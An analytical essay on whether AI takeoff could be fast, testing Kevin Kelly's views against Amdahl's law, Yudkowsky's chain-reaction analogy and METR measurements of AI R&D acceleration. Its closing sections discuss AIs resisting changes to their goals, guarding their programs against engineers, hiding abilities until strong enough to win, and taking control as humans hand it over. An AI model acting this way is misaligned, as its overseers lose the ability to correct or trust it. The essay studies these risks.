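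*Think Twice* gives the example of a robot that runs experiments in parallel by adding 23 nanolitres of each of 1,536 compounds to "1,536 assay plates" at once. The writer probably meant a single plate with 1,536 small wells. *Quantitative High-Throughput Screen Identifies Inhibitors of the Schistosoma mansoni Redox Cascade* (2008), a search for drugs against a parasitic worm, describes similar equipment. A tool with 1,536 pins transfers 23 nanolitres into each well, and the test of the worm's enzymes takes less than half an hour.

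Researchers looking for drugs against a rare skin cancer used the same method in *High-throughput screening identifies Aurora kinase B as a critical therapeutic target* (2025), but they tested living cells and had to wait 72 hours for each result. Running 1,536 of these tests one after another would take more than twelve years. A full plate runs them all in three days, but the robot cannot shorten that time. A project that needs ten rounds of tests, each based on the results of the last, takes at least thirty days however many robots it has. Kelly had this kind of sequence in mind when he wrote that immortality would take many generations of experiments on living organisms.

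Choosing experiments well can reduce the number needed. *Think Twice* speculates that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, and there are simple cases where this is possible. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a parasite. Testing them one at a time could take 1,023 tests. A chemist could instead mix 512 of them and test the mixture to learn which half contains the active compound. Repeating this with the remaining half each time finds the compound in ten tests. In practice, compounds can interfere with each other and tests are sometimes wrong, so the reduction is usually smaller.

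Choosing which experiments to run matters most when there are too many candidates for any robot to test. According to *Patient-derived stem cells*, testing every theoretical drug compound against every human biological target could take as many as 10¹² tests. A machine that finished a 1,536-well plate every minute would need more than 1,200 years. *Think Twice* describes hypothetical warehouses of robots running hundreds of millions of experiments at once, which could finish 10¹² half-hour enzyme tests in months. But most of the results would be useless, and the promising compounds would still need slower tests in cells, animals and people.

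The writer's example of faster research is the Second World War, which he or she credits with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. The writer guesses that innovation was three or four times faster than before the war, but admits that the figure is subjective. It is probably too high, since both radar and a jet aircraft had worked before the war began. But the war shows that money, staff and urgency can shorten a research programme even when cells and metals behave as they did before. An AI would need similar resources to do the same.

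A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law shows how much these savings matter. If experiments take up a share *f* of a project's time, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

A ten-year project with eight years of experiments and two years of thinking has an *f* of 0.8. Instant thought would shorten it to eight years, making it only 1.25 times faster. If better methods also cut the experiments to two years, the whole project would take two years, making it five times faster. Cutting the experiments to two years without speeding up thought would make the project 2.5 times faster, a bigger gain than from instant thought alone.

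*Think Twice* calls it absurd to suppose that thinking ten million times faster would have a negligible effect on science. But if *f* is the share of research time that faster thinking can't shorten, science would speed up only about 1.25 times when *f* is 0.8, and about 100 times when *f* is 0.01. Kelly's argument requires *f* to be large and hard to reduce. *Think Twice* requires that a clever enough mind could shrink the experiments, which the formula allows for only if we change the number of years they take. Neither Kelly nor *Think Twice* estimates *f* for any real project, and it surely varies a lot between fields.

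On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Think Twice* agreed that superintelligence would be a big deal but thought that the slowest parts of civilisation would hold the rest back. The reader's best example was the Large Hadron Collider, because particle accelerators have nothing like Moore's law, the steady doubling in the number of components on a computer chip. Robots working in parallel don't help much here, because a thousand small colliders cannot produce the collision energy of one large one.

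### Simulations, old data and pure theory

Simulation is the most obvious way to avoid waiting for an experiment. *Think Twice* argues that if computers can emulate a human brain, they can also simulate simpler things, such as trees. A superintelligence could then run its model of the world millions of times faster than real time and find rules of thumb that reduce the computation needed for later simulations. Kelly's 2017 essay on The Technium does not mention *Think Twice*, but it accepts that simulations can help scientists pick out the most promising ideas.

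Kelly is right that simulations run fast only by leaving things out, but often the missing details don't matter. Astronomers can calculate where Mars will be in ten years in a fraction of a second because they can ignore its rocks and weather. *Think Twice* points out that engineers design bridges in the same way, by applying laws that other people have already tested. Scientists need experiments to find out which details a model can safely omit, but they can then reuse the model without repeating the experiments.

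In some fields, calculations can't include every detail. A unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Describing their joint quantum state exactly, with just ten points along each dimension of space, takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. The simplest common one often gets the *band gap*, a property that determines the colour of an LED, wrong by a factor of two. A superintelligence might find better approximations, but it would have to check them against measurements or a more accurate calculation.

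Another LessWrong reader suggested that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from data scientists had already collected. *Think Twice*'s author asked for concrete cases in which this sort of research had led to breakthroughs. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has since become a very good example. Its 2020 version predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It had learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which laboratories had been adding structures since 1971. Determining a single structure could take months or years.

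Kelly wrote that nobody could work out how the human body works by reading all the scientific literature. AlphaFold did something like this for one part of the problem, predicting protein shapes from existing data much faster than new experiments could have found them. But it relied on experiments that had taken other people decades. Kelly thinks we do not yet have enough of the right data about ageing. Even when researchers know a protein's shape, they need further tests to find out whether a drug that binds to it will help a patient.

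Mathematics needs no experiments of this kind, so *f* is zero and the formula gives a speed-up of *s*. Theoretical physics can also get some way without new experiments, so Kelly's claim that smarter physicists would learn nothing new without a collider is too strong. In 1931, Paul Dirac predicted from his own equation a particle with the mass of an electron and the opposite charge. But he could not show from the equation alone that the particle existed. Carl Anderson found it in 1932 in cosmic-ray tracks in a cloud chamber.

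## Whether Kelly's points defeat fast takeoff

Kelly's essays conflate three claims about AI: that it would transform the world almost at once, that it could improve itself quickly, and that it could endanger humanity. None implies the others. An AI might become far more capable within weeks and still have to wait years for the results of a clinical trial. An AI that took thirty years to surpass people could still be dangerous.

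Kelly's point that experiments take calendar time counts mainly against instant transformation. His examples on The Technium in 2008 were fusion reactors and cures for ageing. Fast takeoff is a claim about how quickly AI itself improves, so the slow metabolism of a cell has no bearing on it. His 2017 essay is more relevant because it argues that inventing better minds also takes experiments and that the output of AI was not growing exponentially. His main argument against danger depends on his being right about takeoff, because it assumes that progress will be slow enough for people to correct their mistakes.

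### Speed and copying

*Think Twice* bases its case for an intelligence explosion on the advantages that digital minds would have over ours, quoting at length a list from *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. A human brain is limited to 85 to 100 billion neurons, while an AI could fill a warehouse with hardware. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second at most, and neurons fire too slowly for a brain to quickly do anything that takes more than about a hundred steps in a row. Engineers could also edit a digital mind and test the result, which nobody can do precisely with a living brain.

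Copying may matter more than any of these. A person who studies for years improves only one mind, but if one AI becomes 10 per cent better at earning money from rented hardware, its owners can replace all their other AIs with copies of it. Copies with the same goals would also avoid many of the disputes that slow human organisations, and they could invest their earnings in further AI research.

Kelly would not deny that such minds are possible. His 2017 list of minds includes one like ours but faster, one that can clone itself and one that can rewrite its own source code. He disagrees about what they could achieve.

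The writer of *Think Twice* arrives at a speed of ten million times human by dividing the two billion cycles per second of a computer chip by the 200 times per second that a neuron can fire. Some of the illustrations that follow are wrong:

| Span of time | Figure in *Think Twice* | Figure at ten million times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of Rome to today, as lived by the fast mind | About two hours | About 2.4 hours |
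| First *Homo sapiens* to today, as lived by the fast mind | A week | 7 to 11 days |
| Dinosaurs to today, as lived by the fast mind | 2,400 years | 7 to 24 years |
| One firing of a human neuron, as it would seem to the fast mind | Decades | About 14 hours |

For one firing of a neuron to feel like two decades, the mind would have to run more than a hundred billion times faster than ours. A more serious problem is that a chip does only some simple arithmetic in each cycle, while the brain's billions of neurons all work at once. If a program needed ten million cycles to do what a brain does in the time of one firing, it would think no faster than a person.

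The faster an AI thinks, the longer physical experiments would also seem to take. At ten million times human speed, a three-day test on living cells would seem to last 82,000 years. Yudkowsky (2013) jokes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* about an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait "twenty thousand subjective years" for its proteins to arrive. The paper is a general study of how AI might improve itself, not a reply to Kelly, but it deals with several of Kelly's points more carefully than the direct replies do.

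One open question is whether adding researchers speeds up science. Yudkowsky thinks science progressed at a roughly constant rate through much of the 20th century, although the number of scientists rose enormously. If this is because each discovery has to wait for the one before, a million copies of an AI would face the same delays. He suspects that human institutions and the slowness of sharing ideas through speech explain more of it, and that copies of an AI would largely avoid both problems. He admits that the sociology of science isn't his field. If he is wrong about the cause, copying helps much less than *Think Twice* supposes.

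### Whether better minds need experiments

Kelly was right when he wrote on The Technium in 2017 that AI researchers depend on trial and error. They train a model, test it, change something and train another. But these experiments run on computers, so the number of chips and the length of a training run limit them.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips, and testing an idea takes 1,000 of them for a week. The laboratory can test ten ideas a week, so if AI researchers come up with a thousand promising ideas in that time, 990 have to wait. Kelly's objection and the bottleneck formula therefore apply here just as they do to experiments on cells.

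AI researchers can ease the limit on experiments in a way biologists can't, because a successful experiment can reduce the computing power that later ones need. If an idea halves the computing power needed for training, the laboratory can test twenty ideas a week on the same chips. Kelly wrote in 2026 that the power needed for a given capability was halving every eight months, and at that rate the laboratory could run eighty tests a week after two years. However, some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. If every test needs a model close in size to the best available, and the best models grow as fast as efficiency improves, the laboratory will still manage only ten tests a week. So Kelly's objection is strong unless small tests are a good guide to large models, in which case it is much weaker.

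In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky treats whether this happens as a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1. If *k* is 0.5, one neutron leads to half a neutron on average, then a quarter, and so on until the reaction dies out.

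Yudkowsky sketches three possible outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", returns fall so quickly that self-improvement soon stops. For example, if the gain is the base-10 logarithm of the work put in, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3. Adding those 3 units to the original work raises the gain only to about 3.0013, and repeating the process adds almost nothing. In a "combustion", a view he roughly attributes to Hanson, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", one AI gets far ahead by improving its own software and acquiring more hardware. His evidence for an explosion includes human evolution, which did not need exponentially more time for each further gain in intelligence. He calls his summary of that history "incredibly oversimplified".

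A commenter on Kaura's post argued that we should expect low returns from better algorithms because mathematicians have proved limits for some problems. For instance, any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Standard methods already come within a few per cent of this, so no AI could do much better. But nobody has proved a comparable limit for training an AI, so we can't tell from this example how much room for improvement is left.

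Fermi's reactor also shows how delays can slow a chain reaction. Its *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared late, and without them the reaction would have died out. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky accepts that the time needed to build new sensors and robots could slow an AI in the same way, and training runs could have the same effect. If each generation of AI needs a three-month training run and is twice as capable as the last on some agreed measure, capability will rise sixteenfold in a year, however fast the AI thinks. A takeoff at that rate would take longer than days but could still be very fast by the standards of governments.

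Yudkowsky's main reply is that a rational agent would put its resources into whatever was holding it back. He observes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are limited more by thought than by equipment, and that researchers who didn't need sleep could speed them up. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their instruments. Applied to AI, this test favours Kelly, because AI companies keep their chips running all night. But a better researcher could still choose better experiments to run on those scarce chips.

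Yudkowsky also argued that if thought alone could predict the structures of proteins, molecular nanotechnology would be "liable to follow very soon thereafter". AlphaFold was predicting many structures accurately by 2020, and six years later there is no such nanotechnology. This suggests that protein structure was only one of several obstacles, as Kelly would have expected. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was imagining a superintelligence that would use the predictions to design new molecules, and AlphaFold is not such a system.

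### Measurements of AI progress

In 2017 Kelly wrote that AIs were not getting "twice as smart every 3 years, or even every 10 years", and that only the resources going into them were growing exponentially. Felten has since provided some support for this in another post on the Princeton CITP blog. He showed that the Elo ratings of chess computers, which measure playing strength, had risen almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially. He raised this as a problem for Good's argument.

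But the straight line depends on the scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 per cent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. A lead of 200 points gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, and 400 points gives 10 to 1. Each extra 100 points multiplies the odds by the same amount, so a steady rise in Elo is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither description is more correct than the other, so we can't tell from the graph whether chess computers are getting exponentially "smarter".

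METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with more obvious practical meaning. It measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. METR first estimated that this length was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later update, it was doubling about every three and a half months for the most recent models in the data, or growing about tenfold a year.

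This is the sort of evidence that Kelly said he couldn't find. He could rightly reply that a task that takes twice as long doesn't need twice the intelligence. But if no score counts as a measure of intelligence, he can't treat the lack of an exponential trend as a sign that progress is slow. The results also depend heavily on how reliable the AI has to be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a figure for that model, released in late 2025, of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

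Even a tenfold rise every year would not show that AI is improving itself, because money and computing power have also been growing quickly. A better test is whether AI research is speeding up, and if so why. METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4.

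METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check all of this.

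These findings count against Kelly's claim that an AI could not do much to invent a better one. They don't show that AI could do this without a growing supply of chips. METR ruled out *faster growth* in computing power as the explanation for the speed-up, but the company was still using more computing power each year.

Tasks that still need people could also limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI agents instantly did half of a laboratory's work while people did the rest at the usual speed, the work would go only twice as fast. A much larger speedup would require AI to take over more of the tasks that people still do.

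If research doubles in speed once and stays there, ten years' worth of progress will take five years, which is not an explosion. If the speed doubles every year, three years will bring as much progress as fourteen did before (2 + 4 + 8). Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year, though he allows in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. A single measured change of speed could be either a one-off gain or the start of a compounding one. Kelly's position was easier to defend in 2017, when nobody had measured a change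 at all.

### Risk without a fast takeoff

Sam Harris and Kelly discussed the nature of intelligence and the singularity in Waking Up's *Landscapes of Mind* (2017). The alignment problem remains no matter who is right about those subjects, because an AI with the wrong goals could do great harm whether it took a week or forty years to develop, and whether its intelligence had one dimension or hundreds.

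Kelly had discussed this danger in *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*. He expected engineers to correct any bad decisions and doubted that an AI would try to stop them. He couldn't see what an AI would gain from making itself unalterable, and he thought it might just as easily decide to let anyone change it. Kaura's post assumes the usual answer, that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist having that goal changed, since it would probably achieve less of the goal after being given a different one. Kelly also suggested that AIs, like people, might need protection against rewriting their own minds too easily. He meant this as a reason to doubt that they would reprogram themselves, but an AI that guarded its program in this way might also guard it against engineers.

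The measurements from 2026 most weaken Kelly's expectation that people would have decades to learn how to correct AIs. A company that makes two years' progress in one has half as long to find and fix its mistakes, though the measurements can't establish that an explosion is coming. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in September 2026, as OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

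Fast research does not necessarily mean immediate danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Kaura concedes more to Kelly on fast takeoff than *Think Twice* does. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, she agrees with him that there is little evidence for exponential growth, and says the physical world is slow enough that explosive growth would require "some pretty complicated postulations". But she thinks even linear or irregular improvement could eventually exceed people's ability to follow it. An AI whose goals differed from ours might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to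 win, so a takeoff that took many years could look sudden to us.

Kaura also answers Kelly's point that an AI can't achieve much just by thinking. People want help with problems they can't solve, so they will give a promising AI data, equipment and ways to act in the world. If it seems to share their values, they will probably hand over control gradually, whether or not they realise it. On this view, an AI doesn't need to invent nanotechnology in isolation, because its users will do the physical work for it. This is Kaura's best argument, and slow experiments don't weaken it, because they would give people longer to become dependent on the AI as well as longer to notice a problem. The argument assumes that an AI could appear trustworthy for years without being so, and how likely that is depends on how well people can test it.

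One commenter on her post accepted nearly all of this but still thought the frightening scenario had a fatal flaw. The commenter argued that if many AIs are at about the same level, those that share ideas and experiments will pull ahead of those that don't. A badly behaved AI would then face a much larger alliance whose members had their own reasons to stop it from ruining the world. This argument is close to Kelly's picture of countless different minds, and it fails if one AI can get far ahead of the others. A slow takeoff would therefore help by making the alliance more likely to form in time.

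Kaura replied that the AIs would cooperate only until one of them, or a group, found a way to exploit the rest. Even if they kept cooperating, their combined goals would suit people only if the flaws in their individual values cancelled out, and she saw no reason to expect this if developers tended to make similar mistakes. She also said that millions of cooperating humans can treat a hated minority terribly. The commenter answered that groups that reward honesty and punish cheating can outcompete groups of cheats, but was less sure about values, since nation states and corporations don't reliably serve most people either. The commenter may well be right that cooperation would last. An alliance of AIs would have a reason to stop a member that threatened the others, but it would protect people only if enough of its members cared what happened to them.
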